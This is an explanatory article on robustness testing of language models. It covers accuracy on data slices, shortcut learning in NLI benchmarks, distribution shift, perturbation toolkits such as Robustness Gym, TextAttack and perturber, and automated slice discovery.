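# Robustness testing of language models: slices, transformations and failures that benchmark scores hide

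## Why a high benchmark score can hide failures

Robustness testing checks whether a language model still gives correct answers when its inputs or working conditions change in ways it should be able to handle. A model is brittle if small or irrelevant changes, such as a typing error or a different name, turn its right answers into wrong ones. Researchers and companies run these tests because a model can score well on a benchmark, the usual measure, and still fail on particular kinds of input, on reworded questions or in real use.

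### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare models. Its makers collect inputs and record the correct answer, or label, for each. An evaluator runs a model on every input, and a grader, which may be a rule, a program or another model, marks each output correct or incorrect. The most common score is accuracy, the number of correct outputs divided by the number of examples.

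A benchmark score matters mainly as an estimate of how the model will do on new inputs, and the estimate holds only if those inputs resemble the test set. Statisticians call the condition "independent and identically distributed", meaning that every example, in training and in testing, is a separate draw from the same source. Developers often met it by splitting one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part. This makes the two parts alike, but it does not guarantee that either resembles the inputs the model will receive in use. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), which presents a software toolkit for robustness tests, gives the example of a model that picks out names in news articles. The model goes out of date as new names enter the news, while its score on the old test set does not change. Today's large models train on text from across the web rather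 than on the training part of one benchmark, but their scores still predict performance on users' inputs only if those inputs resemble the test items.

### What an average conceals

Take an invented example. An online shop uses a classifier that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative, a simple form of sentiment analysis, the task of working out what opinion or feeling a text expresses. The shop tests it on 1,000 reviews and it gets 950 right, or 95%. Forty of the reviews contain a negation ("not bad at all", "never had a problem with it"). On those forty the classifier gets 22 right, which is 55% and not much better than tossing a coin. On the other 960 it gets 928 right, or 96.7%. The overall score is the weighted sum:

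0.04 × 55% + 0.96 × 96.7% = 95%

The forty reviews form a slice, a subset of test examples that share a stated property. They account for 4% of the data and 18 of the 50 errors. If the shop removed them from the test set, the overall score would rise by only 1.7 points, and if the classifier got all forty wrong, it would still score 92.8%. The average weights each slice by its size, which may have little to do with how much the slice matters. A shop that relies on the classifier to catch complaints like "does not switch off" has reason to give negation much more weight than 4%.

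### Right answers by the wrong route

A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the benchmark but may not elsewhere. The classic demonstrations are from 2018 and 2019, on models that the field has long since replaced. They use natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction).

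For SNLI and MultiNLI (also known as MNLI), two large benchmarks for the task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. The classifier had no premise to infer from, so it should have done no better than always picking the most common label, which scores about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets.

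The workers habitually used "nobody", "no" or "never" to contradict a premise. For a true hypothesis, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral one, they added a purpose or a cause. Some of these habits may come from the instructions for SNLI, which give an example premise about two running dogs, a true hypothesis about "animals outdoors" and a neutral one about puppies running "to catch a stick".

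Gururangan and colleagues also examined how far the cues might have helped full models, which do read the premise. They split each test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right ("Easy") and the rest ("Hard"). DIIN, the strongest of the three models they tried, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with that conclusion but does not quite prove it, since Easy items also contain sound inferences (a dog is an animal) and may just be easier. Even on the Hard part, DIIN scored far above chance.

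In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed which shortcuts a model might learn from MNLI, then built a test set, HANS, on which a model using those shortcuts would fail. All three shortcuts rely on shared words. A model might answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit of it. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples per template, 30,000 in all. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing yields 50%.

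They tested four models trained on MNLI. The best was BERT, then a leading model, with 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its results on HANS:

| Shortcut | A pair on which it fails | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
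| Grammatical unit | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, but its average over all six cells is about 55%, which could be mistaken for guessing. Some of the sentences are also tricky for people. Crowd workers got 76% right and linguists 97%, but the workers were about equally accurate on the two labels (75% and 77%), unlike the models.

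The training data largely explain this. MNLI's training set holds 2,158 examples that support the same-words shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so a model that adopts the shortcut loses little accuracy in training. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in every cell of the table. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the templates, since results on sentence types that they held back from training were mixed. The MNLI scores are more troubling for anyone who relies on benchmarks, because they barely changed. The retrained BERT scored 84.4% and the original 84.1%, a difference too small to reveal that the original had been wrong every time on pairs like the doctors and the lawyer.

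### When the inputs come from somewhere else

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) measured it in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They used SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question by selecting part of the text. Its main score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of a reference answer.

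A model may do worse on a new test set for more than one reason. Write L for the model's average error, S for the old test set, drawn from a source D, and S′ for the new one, drawn from a source D′. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of reusing the test set. Developers keep the models that do well on S, so scores on S come to overstate how good those models are. The second is the effect of distribution shift. The third is random sampling error, which is small when the new set is large.

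To separate the effect of reusing a test set from the effect of changing the kind of text, Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's original data collection procedure, with the same instructions and the same kind of crowd workers, on fresh Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on all four. On the fresh Wikipedia text, scores differed from the old ones by 1.5 points on average, and later models lost no more than earlier ones, so years of competition on one test set had not made it a poor measure of performance on similar text. On the other texts, scores dropped by an average of 3.8 points for the New York Times, 14.0 for Reddit and 17.4 for Amazon.

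The new texts were only slightly harder for people. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions on each set themselves, and their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. They had practised on 500 examples first, so this is a demanding human baseline. On the original SQuAD test, the top model, XLNet, and the human average both scored 95.1. On the Amazon reviews, XLNet scored 81.7 and the humans 92.1. Models that ranked higher on SQuAD mostly ranked higher on the new texts too, so the benchmark was still a good guide to which model to pick, but it was a poor guide to how well that model would handle product reviews.

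### Four ways to look for failures

Goel and colleagues sort the methods for finding such weaknesses into four kinds, and the invented review classifier can illustrate them all. The cheapest is to measure accuracy on slices of the existing test data, for instance on the forty reviews with a negation. (Goel and colleagues use "slice" more widely, for any collection of test examples, transformed ones included.)

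A transformation is a rule that edits a test input. The shop might add typing errors to each review or replace "kettle" with "toaster". Both edits are label-preserving, meaning they don't change the correct answer, so a classifier that gives different answers to the original and edited versions is wrong on at least one of them. The accuracy drop is the classifier's accuracy on the original reviews minus its accuracy on the edited ones, in percentage points.

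Testers can write new examples to cover what the existing data lack. A tester at the shop could write fifty sarcastic reviews, or fifty in the style of teenagers, and label them by hand. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for writing such tests systematically. A program can also search for failures by trying one edit after another on a review that the classifier gets right and keeping any that flip the answer. This can find edits that testers would be unlikely to think of, such as adding a nonsense word to the end of a review.

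### What robustness is not

Robustness and average accuracy are different properties. Suppose one review classifier scores 80% on both the original reviews and misspelt versions of them, while another falls from 95% to 90%. The first loses no accuracy, but the second is the better choice because it is more accurate on both kinds of review. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, for example if the misspellings make thirty right answers wrong and thirty wrong answers right.

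Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same question. A tester who rewords a question once and gets a new answer can't tell whether the rewording or the randomness caused the change. To separate the two, the tester needs to know how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt only once, so they treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit.

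Security concerns opponents who try to fool the classifier. Someone who wants fake reviews to pass as genuine praise will search for a phrase that works, however rare it is in ordinary writing. Everyday robustness concerns customers who type badly or write about a new product, with no intention of fooling the classifier. The search methods are much the same for both, but a failure that only a determined attacker would find matters a lot in a security review and may barely change a shop's accuracy figures.

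### Do current models still have these weaknesses?

Part of the older evidence, from models such as BERT and XLNet, holds less well for newer models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models, including Qwen3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on natural language inference. It used new items built from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models can have seen. Some items followed MNLI's style, and others left out the best-known words that give away the answer in MNLI. The models scored 93–98% on the items without these words, so they can evidently draw the inference without those cues, though the items were easy and most had only one human check.

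The cues still work, however. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the others, and each of the eight models kept more on the MNLI-style items. A high MNLI score is therefore not enough to tell whether a model relied on these cues.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied the hypothesis-only test to multiple-choice exams by training a small model on the answer options without the questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on its successor MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. They point out that a model that sees the whole question does not necessarily use this shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic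 Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) adds that some success without the question is legitimate, because a model may infer the question from the options and then solve it.

Other results are harder to explain away. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that twelve current models matched or beat experts on medical multiple-choice questions, but did much worse on the same questions without the options. Part of that drop is expected, since recalling an answer is harder than recognising one, but doctors don't get a list of options when they see a patient. Romanou and colleagues found that typing errors and similar slips still lower the scores of even Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by several points. Current models can plainly do many of the things BERT failed at, so the question is how often they stop doing them when the wording, the source of the text or the setting changes.

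## Deciding what to test and choosing the tools

Someone testing the invented review classifier soon has too many options, because each of the four kinds of test has many variants and the shop could combine most of them. Goel and colleagues found that the tools available in 2020 helped people write such tests but gave little guidance on which to run next.

The tools also limited the kinds of test their users could run. CheckList let testers write examples from templates, but they needed another program, TextAttack, to search for edits that make a model fail. Anyone who wanted to do both had to connect two programs that organised the work differently.

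Results were also hard to keep and share. To measure how much people reported, Goel and colleagues collected the model cards on the Hugging Face Hub, a public website where users publish models. A model card is a short document describing a model, and its template has an entry for evaluation results. On 22 September 2020, the Hub held 3,301 models. Of these, 2,133 had a card, 922 had a card that wasn't blank, and 197 (6.0% of all models) had a card with any evaluation information.

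The count doesn't measure how much testing developers did, because they may have published their results elsewhere or kept them private. It also weights obscure and popular models equally, and it predates the long reports that large AI companies now publish with their models. But 6.0% is probably too high as a measure of robustness reporting, because a card counted if it included any evaluation result.

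### Choosing the next test

Goel and colleagues propose a loop in which the tester chooses a test, builds it and records the result. They call these steps Contemplate, Create and Consolidate. The choice of test depends on the task, the goal, the available resources and the results of earlier tests.

For a well-studied task, published research has already identified likely weaknesses, such as negation in natural language inference, and public test sets such as HANS are ready to use. These sets save work, but repeatedly tuning a model against one can inflate its scores on that set. Some tests also work only with certain forms of input. A tester can sort inference items by how many words the premise and hypothesis share, but each of the shop's reviews is a single text, with no second text to compare it with.

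The goal matters because the same model may need quite different tests for different purposes. Goel and colleagues distinguish three goals:

- **Generalization**, meaning how well the model copes with unfamiliar inputs. Useful tests include data from another source, sets like HANS that target a known shortcut, slices of existing data and paraphrases.
- **Bias**, such as different treatment of men and women. For some tasks, testers can use a published set. Otherwise they can take the slice of examples that mention a group, or swap the words that identify it.
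- **Security**, for which a search for damaging edits is the natural choice.

The kinds of test differ most clearly in how much computing power they need. To measure accuracy on a slice, the invented shop can reuse the 1,000 predictions it already has. Each transformation of the whole test set needs 1,000 new predictions. A search that tries 50 edits on every review needs 50,000, and the shop must pay for each one if it uses a hosted model billed per request. Goel and colleagues therefore advise testers with little computing power to use slices and avoid searches.

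Transformations suit teams that are short of data or staff. A hospital that cannot get more clinical notes, for example, can edit the ones it has. Writing new examples takes the most labour, and writing rules to pick out slices can also take time, but standard programs that paraphrase text or add typing errors are ready to run. Goel and colleagues also suggest using a language model to generate examples. A team's expertise also limits its choice, since new examples in a specialised field may need an expert to write them and an unusual search may need a programmer.

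Goel and colleagues suggest starting with easy, general tests on large slices, such as comparing long reviews with short ones, then moving to harder, narrower tests where the results reveal weak spots. Testers should keep the old tests and rerun them as regression tests whenever the model changes, to check that it still handles what it handled before.

This advice is sensible, but it is closer to a checklist than a method because it doesn't tell the tester what to do when the considerations conflict, for example when security is the goal and there is no money for a search. Goel and colleagues admit they have no "silver bullet" and present the guidance as a start on the problem. They don't compare it with other ways of choosing tests, so we don't know whether it finds more failures than an experienced tester's hunches would.

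### How Robustness Gym works

Robustness Gym is a Python library that puts all four kinds of test into one format, so the same code can score them all. The library uses "slice" broadly to mean any dataset, whether the tester made it by filtering, editing, searching for or writing examples.

The library separates the slow part of the work from the quick part. First, it runs an analysis over every example and stores the output next to the text. For the invented shop, the analysis might split each review into words and label the nouns, verbs and names. This step, called a cached operation in the library, can take a long time on a large dataset, but it only has to run once.

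Next, a slice builder uses the text and the stored information to make slices. One builder keeps every example that contains a word from a given list, so the shop could give it "not", "never" and "no". Another sorts examples by length. According to Robustness Gym's guide, a builder also returns a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each example and a column for each slice. The shop could use this table to check whether two weak slices overlap. If most of the negated reviews are also long, low accuracy on both slices may have a single cause.

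The tester then collects the slices in a test bench, which has a version number and a record of where each slice came from and which builders produced it. If someone repeats the test a year later, after a colleague has added "hardly" to the list of negation words, accuracy on the "negation" slice may change even though the model is the same, and they can use the record to find out why.

Finally, the library runs the model on the test bench and produces a report. In a sample report for BERT on SNLI, simulated typing errors lower the accuracy, and a column with the mix of predicted labels shows that BERT predicts "contradiction" much more often on the misspelt text. This shift gives a developer a clue about what goes wrong, and the accuracy figure alone would not show it.

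### The Salesforce case study

Goel and colleagues tried the loop on a commercial sentiment classifier, Einstein, from the software company Salesforce. They worked online for three hours with one member of the team that built it. The team supplied its evaluation data and fetched the classifier's predictions for the examples it received. A laptop without a graphics processor (GPU) was enough for the rest of the work.

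The team was most concerned about bias, so the session began with slices of texts that contained one of nine words for identity groups. Accuracy on these was no worse than average. The team had already examined how its classifier responded to mentions of race, gender, religion and ethnicity, which may be why these slices showed no problem.

The later rounds found more. On slices built from topic words, performance fell by up to 18% on some topics. Four transformations that imitated typing errors or paraphrased the text lowered it by 6%, and a public sentiment dataset from outside the company lowered it by 5%. In all, the session covered 172 slices of the team's own data, and on 12 of them Goel and colleagues report a significant drop. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 172 as the total for every kind of test.)

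The 12 weak slices call for some caution because the account of the session doesn't give the slice sizes, the test behind the word "significant" or whether the percentages are percentage points. If the researchers used a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, chance alone would flag about nine of the 172 slices, even for a classifier with no weak topics. An 18% drop would be hard to explain by chance on a large slice, but on a slice of twenty texts it could be three or four unlucky errors.

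The study is weak evidence that Robustness Gym is easy to use. The participant gave the library five out of five for ease of use and likelihood of adopting it, but one of the researchers had shared their screen and run every test. Several of the researchers also worked for Salesforce, so the participant was rating colleagues' work. The session does show that someone who knows the library can run a broad set of tests in an afternoon and find problems outside the area a team was worried about. Goel and colleagues recommended retraining on edited examples, but they couldn't retrain the classifier themselves, so they couldn't test whether the repair would have worked.

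They also used the library to study summarization and entity linking, the task of matching names in a text to entries in a database.

### The toolkits in 2026

Much of the software from this period has had little or no recent maintenance. Robustness Gym's documentation still described the library as "under active development" in August 2026, but Safety CLI's December 2024 package record, *Robustnessgym*, lists the latest release as 30 September 2021.

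CheckList and TextAttack have slightly better maintenance records. According to an April 2025 check by Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, CheckList's code last changed in January 2024 and TextAttack's in July 2024. TextAttack 0.3.10, which was listed in QData's *Releases* by May 2024, was still the latest version in April 2026, according to DepScope's *textattack*. TextFlint, another toolkit for transforming test data, had gone more than two years without a change by April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Topic*.

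| Toolkit | What it does | What it needs | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Gym | Builds slices of all four kinds, scores them and writes reports | Python and a dataset in a supported format | Latest known release September 2021 |
| CheckList | Helps people write test cases from templates | Python, notebook software and someone to write the templates | Last known change January 2024 |
| TextAttack | Searches for edits that make a model fail, and edits training data | Python and many model predictions; a GPU helps | Last known change July 2024; no newer version by April 2026 |
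| TextFlint | Applies general and task-specific edits in several languages | Python and a model to test | No change for over two years by April 2025 |
| NL-Augmenter | Collects transformations that many contributors wrote | Python and a suitable transformation for the task | Unclear |
| PromptBench | Tests how models respond to reworded instructions | Python and access to a model | Unclear |
| Brittlebench wrapper | Edits existing benchmarks, then runs and scores models on them | A benchmark in the right format, access to a model and, for large open models, a GPU | New in 2026 |
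| perturber | Applies one edit to a text and returns the result | Python or a web connection, plus separate software to run and score the model | New in October 2026 |

The records for CheckList and TextFlint end in spring 2025, so their developers may have updated them since. Old code is a bigger problem for some tools than for others. TextAttack needs 66 other packages, according to DepScope, and a change in any of them could stop it from working. CheckList's test cases are only sentences with expected answers, so a tester can keep using them without CheckList itself. Code can also stay useful after its toolkit falls out of use. CRFM HELM, the documentation of a Stanford evaluation framework, refers readers to NL-Augmenter's code for details of how HELM inserts Chinese synonyms.

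For a large language model, the Brittlebench wrapper is the most complete of the newer options. It works on top of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks that had reached version 0.4.12 by May 2026 (EleutherAI, *lm-eval 0.4.12*). The wrapper edits the questions in a text benchmark that the harness supports, and the harness runs the rest of the evaluation.

Romanou and colleagues used about 300 GPU-hours for their whole study, but a single run of an open model took only 5 to 15 minutes on one GPU. A tester could therefore try ten edits on one benchmark in about one to two and a half hours. Their paper checks Brittlebench and earlier work, including TextFlint and PromptBench, against a list, and only Brittlebench covers every item. Because they chose the items themselves, the comparison is stronger evidence of what Brittlebench does than of its superiority.

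The wrapper is less suited to the invented shop, because the shop's reviews aren't a standard benchmark. The shop could prepare them for the harness, or use perturber to edit them and its own code to score the classifier. It hardly needs a toolkit to measure accuracy on slices, because a few lines of code can select the reviews that contain a negation and count the errors. Robustness Gym's most useful ideas, such as storing the results of slow analysis and recording how each slice was made, can also be applied without the library.

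### When two studies mean different things by "typos"

Suppose two studies of the invented classifier report accuracy drops "under typos", one of 2 points and the other of 9. The second study may have tested a weaker version of the classifier, or it may have put more typing errors into each review. The label "typos" doesn't specify how many words to change, whether to leave short words alone, or whether a wrong letter should come from a neighbouring key.

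TextAttack alone has several ways to produce typing errors. Its guide, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists one method that inserts, deletes, swaps and replaces letters within a limit on the total amount of change. Another chooses replacement letters by their position on the keyboard, limits the number of words it changes and skips the shortest words. There is no reason to expect the two methods to reduce a model's accuracy by the same amount.

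Tran (2026), of IBM Research, argues in *perturber* that researchers add to the problem when they write their own version of each edit. Tran proposes a shared catalogue of 68 edits, each with a fixed name, definition and settings, so that two studies that use the same entry make the same change. The catalogue has separate entries for simple letter errors, errors modelled on how people mistype, and errors that a language model writes. Of the 68 edits, 59 are for ordinary testing. One of the others returns the text unchanged, as a baseline, and the remaining eight, including some that hide instructions in the text, fall outside Tran's definition of a robustness test.

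A program sends perturber a text, the name of an edit, any settings and a seed, which is a number that fixes the random choices. The same combination always gives the same result unless the edit relies on a language model. Sixteen edits do, mostly paraphrases, and Tran doesn't promise repeatable results for them. The tool applies one edit at a time, so anyone who wants several needs to apply them in sequence. They also need to report the order, because it can change the result. Putting "hello world" in title case and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", and merging them first gives a different result. The tool can also run ten of Brittlebench's original edits, so a tester can repeat that study's changes exactly.

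In Tran's checks, the 63 edits that don't use a language model gave identical results every time, and calling perturber directly or over the web made no difference. The evidence that the edits preserve meaning is weaker. Tran asked a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether the meaning stayed the same in 313 pairs of original and edited texts. It accepted every change to layout, padding or conventions such as date formats, and 74% of the word-level changes. Its average acceptance rate was 67% for all the edits that Tran counts as meaning-preserving and 15% for those that deliberately change the content.

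Tran attributes part of the shortfall to the design of the edits. An emotional opening, for instance, does add something to a message. This explanation is less convincing for edits to individual characters, which are supposed to leave the text readable, so a good judge should accept them. The judge also accepted at least one doubtful pair, in which "What is the capital of France" becomes a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly have the same answer. The pairs also came from only six original texts, so a tester who plans to use one of these edits should read a sample of its output first.

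A shared catalogue removes only one source of disagreement, and only if other researchers adopt it. Two studies can apply identical typing errors and still differ in the model version, the instructions or the grader. They can also lose information by reporting only averages. Tran gives an early result from a larger study of school science questions, in which the tool swapped easily confused words such as "of" and "off". Average accuracy fell by less than a point, but about fifty of each model's 1,172 answers changed.

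## Measuring accuracy on subsets of the data

After a benchmark run, calculating the accuracy on a slice is easy. Choosing which slice to look at is harder, and telling whether a low score reflects a real weakness or chance is harder still.

### Choosing slices in advance

A tester who suspects a weakness can write a filter that selects examples to test for it. The filter can search for words, sort by length, or use a score the tester defines. Goel and colleagues describe a filter for natural language inference that keeps the 10% of pairs whose premise and hypothesis differ most in length, to check whether a model treats similar length as a sign of entailment.

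Some properties take a second model or a person to identify. A topic classifier can pick out reviews of kettles, but sarcasm usually takes a human reader. Dialect and social group are hard to identify because few datasets record who wrote a text. A filter for the word "women" finds texts about women, and accuracy on those may be quite different from accuracy on texts by women.

Filters also include some wrong examples and miss some right ones. If the invented shop searches for "not", "never" and "no", it will catch "not only cheap but excellent", which is plain praise, and miss "fails to switch off". Wrongly included examples dilute the result. If they make up a third of a slice, and the classifier does as well on them as usual, the measured gap is only two-thirds of the true one.

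The gap itself is a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on all examples − accuracy on the slice

For the forty negated reviews in the invented shop's test set, it is 95% − 55%, or 40 percentage points. Some researchers compare the slice with the remaining examples instead. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, then

gap to the whole = (1 − p) × gap to the rest

Whether a slice is compared with the overall average or with the rest of the data makes little difference if it contains 4% of the data. But if it contains two-thirds, comparing it with the overall average shows only a third of its deficit relative to the rest, because the slice makes up most of that average.

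Small slices give imprecise answers. If a model gets a share a of n examples right, a rough 95% interval for its true accuracy on such examples is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

With 50 examples and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is plus or minus 11 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, so 200 examples give a margin of about 5.5 points and 800 give about 2.8.

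On the shop's negated reviews, the interval runs from about 40% to 70%. Although the interval is wide, its top is still far below 95%, so the weakness is real. Getting 17 of twenty sarcastic reviews right would not show a weakness as clearly, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% on sarcasm would do that badly or worse about one time in thirteen. The formula also breaks down near 100%. If the classifier gets all twenty right, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a classifier with a true accuracy of 86% would also get all twenty right about one time in twenty.

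### Entity linking and rare names

Named entity linking matches the names in a text to database entries, usually Wikipedia articles. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first "Lincoln" should link to the car maker and the second to the city in Nebraska. Goel and colleagues compared commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon with three academic systems, Bootleg, REL and WAT. Amazon's service only finds the names, so they added a text-matching rule to link them. They also tested Pop, a rule that ignores the sentence and always picks the most popular entry for a name.

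Their larger test used 100,000 names in 37,492 sentences from Wikipedia. They measured recall, the share of labelled names that a system linked correctly, and grouped the names by how often the entity appears in Wikipedia. The groups ran from popular "head" entities through "torso" and "tail" to "toe" entities, which hardly ever appear. They also made narrower slices within each group. One contained names for which the most popular candidate was at least five times as popular as the next but was not the correct entry. Another contained sentences that also mention a related entity, which a system could use as a clue.

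Every system did much better on head entities than on tail and toe entities. Bootleg led overall, 12 points ahead of Microsoft, which was more than 16 points ahead of the other two services. But on the most popular names, Google beat Microsoft by more than 11 points. An overall ranking would not have shown that a customer linking celebrity news had reason to prefer Google, while one interested in obscure companies had reason to prefer Microsoft.

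Bootleg's lead deserves some caution because the slices came from the paper that introduced Bootleg. Christopher Ré worked on both that paper and the one by Goel and colleagues. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of slices may partly explain why Bootleg looked consistent.

The other test used AIDA, a widely used benchmark of news text, and its score also penalised wrong links. Pop beat all three commercial services, the best of them by 1.7 points. It also failed on much the same kinds of sentences as they did, such as those about American basketball, football and ice hockey. Goel and colleagues conclude that the services mostly return the popular answer instead of using the sentence to identify the entity. The similar pattern of errors is better evidence for this than the 1.7-point lead.

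Scores were also lower on sentences with uncapitalized names. Google scored 54.1% when every labelled name was capitalized and 38.2% when none were. Microsoft's score fell from 66.0% to 35.7%. These gaps suggest that the services rely on capitals to spot names, but they don't prove it, because the two groups of sentences may differ in other ways. To isolate the effect, a tester has to take the same sentences and change only the capitals.

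These results describe the services as they were around 2020, but some of the difficulties persisted across the field. *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems* (2023) found that even the best systems had trouble with rare mentions, partial names and metonyms, such as "Washington" for the American government. It also found problems in AIDA, which is another reason not to read much into a small lead on that benchmark.

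### Summaries that reword and leave out

Slices can depend on the reference answer as well as the input. Goel and colleagues examined seven summarization systems on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and sorted the examples by five properties of the human-written reference summary. Three of the properties require a program that matches each summary sentence to the article sentence sharing the most wording with it.

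| Property | How to calculate it | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractiveness | 1 − the share of the summary's words or phrases that occur in the article | The summary uses its own wording |
| Distillation | 1 − the share of the article's words or phrases that occur in the summary | The summary leaves out most of the article |
| Position | Average position of the matched article sentences | The information comes from late in the article |
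| Dispersion | Variance of those positions | The information comes from all over the article |
| Order | Rank correlation between the order of the summary sentences and the order of their matches | The summary follows the article's order |

Suppose a summary has two sentences that match the first and seventh sentences of the article. Its position is 4, the average of 1 and 7. Its dispersion is 9, because each match is three sentences from the average and dispersion is the average of the squared distances.

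All seven systems did worst on the most distilled summaries and also did poorly on the most abstractive ones. Systems that copy sentences from the article scored at least 9 points higher when the information came early than when it came late. For PEGASUS, which writes its own sentences, the difference was 5.9 points.

The systems also did well and badly on the same slices, even though they work in very different ways. On the most abstractive slice, T5, a large neural network that writes its own text, fell 9 points below its overall score. So did Lead-3, which just copies the first three sentences.

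The scoring metric, ROUGE-1, may explain much of this. It counts the words that a system's summary shares with the reference. References in the most abstractive slice have, by definition, many words that aren't in the article, so a system can write a good summary there and still share few words with the reference. Goel and colleagues suspect that the metric misses real differences between systems. A slice gap shows where the score is low, but the tester has to read some of the outputs to find out whether the model or the metric caused it.

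### Searching combinations of features

Testers find only the weaknesses they think to look for, so researchers have tried to automate the search. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presented Slice Finder, a program that does this for data in tables. The paper's main example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

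Slice Finder compares slices by their loss, a penalty for each prediction that is higher when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The model's average loss was 0.35 overall, 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with a doctorate. Men made up two-thirds of the data, which pulled the overall average towards theirs, so their loss was only 0.06 above that average but 0.19 above the women's. Chung and colleagues therefore compare each slice with the remaining examples.

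They require a slice to pass two tests. One is Welch's t-test, which asks whether the difference in loss is too large to put down to chance:

t = (mean loss on the slice − mean loss on the rest) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the individual losses in the slice and in the rest, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. In a very large dataset, even a trivial difference will pass. The other test therefore concerns the effect size, which doesn't grow with the number of examples:

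effect size = √2 × (mean loss on the slice − mean loss on the rest) / √(v₁ + v₂)

An effect size of 1 means that the averages are about one standard deviation apart. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect size for men was 0.28.

Checking every combination of features is expensive. A table with 15 features of five values each has 75 slices with one condition, 2,625 with two and 56,875 with three. Slice Finder therefore starts with the simplest and works downwards. If the invented shop recorded the length, product type and presence of a negation for each review, the search would go like this:

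1. Take every single value, such as "long" or "kettle" or "has a negation", as a slice and calculate its effect size.
2. Put the slices that reach a chosen effect size in a queue, largest slice first, and set the others aside.
3. Run the significance test on each slice in the queue. Report the ones that pass and set the others aside.
4. Add one more condition to each slice set aside, for example "long and kettle". Skip any combination that lies wholly inside a slice already on the report.
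5. Repeat from step 2 with the new slices until the report has as many slices as the user asked for or no combinations remain.

The rule in step 4 keeps the report short, because a user who knows that the model does poorly on negated reviews doesn't also need "negated and long" and "negated and about kettles". But if nearly all the errors on negated reviews came from long ones, the program would report "negation" and never test "negated and long".

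Chung and colleagues tested the search by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices, so that the model's answers there would look no better than guesses. On artificial data, the search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which divides the data into groups that can't overlap. Both did much better than grouping similar examples, which aren't necessarily hard for the model. The groups formed that way had an average effect size around zero.

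*AutoSlicer* (2022), a later program for the same kind of search, skips slices below a minimum size and uses the results of the significance tests to select which slices to divide further. Both programs need a table of features, so for text someone has to choose which features to compute. The search can't find a weakness that none of those features describes.

### Grouping errors by meaning

Newer methods replace the table with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text or an image. After training, the network gives similar numbers to items with similar content, so a program can treat each list as a point and measure the distance between them. "The kettle leaks" should be close to "Water drips from the base", although they share hardly any words.

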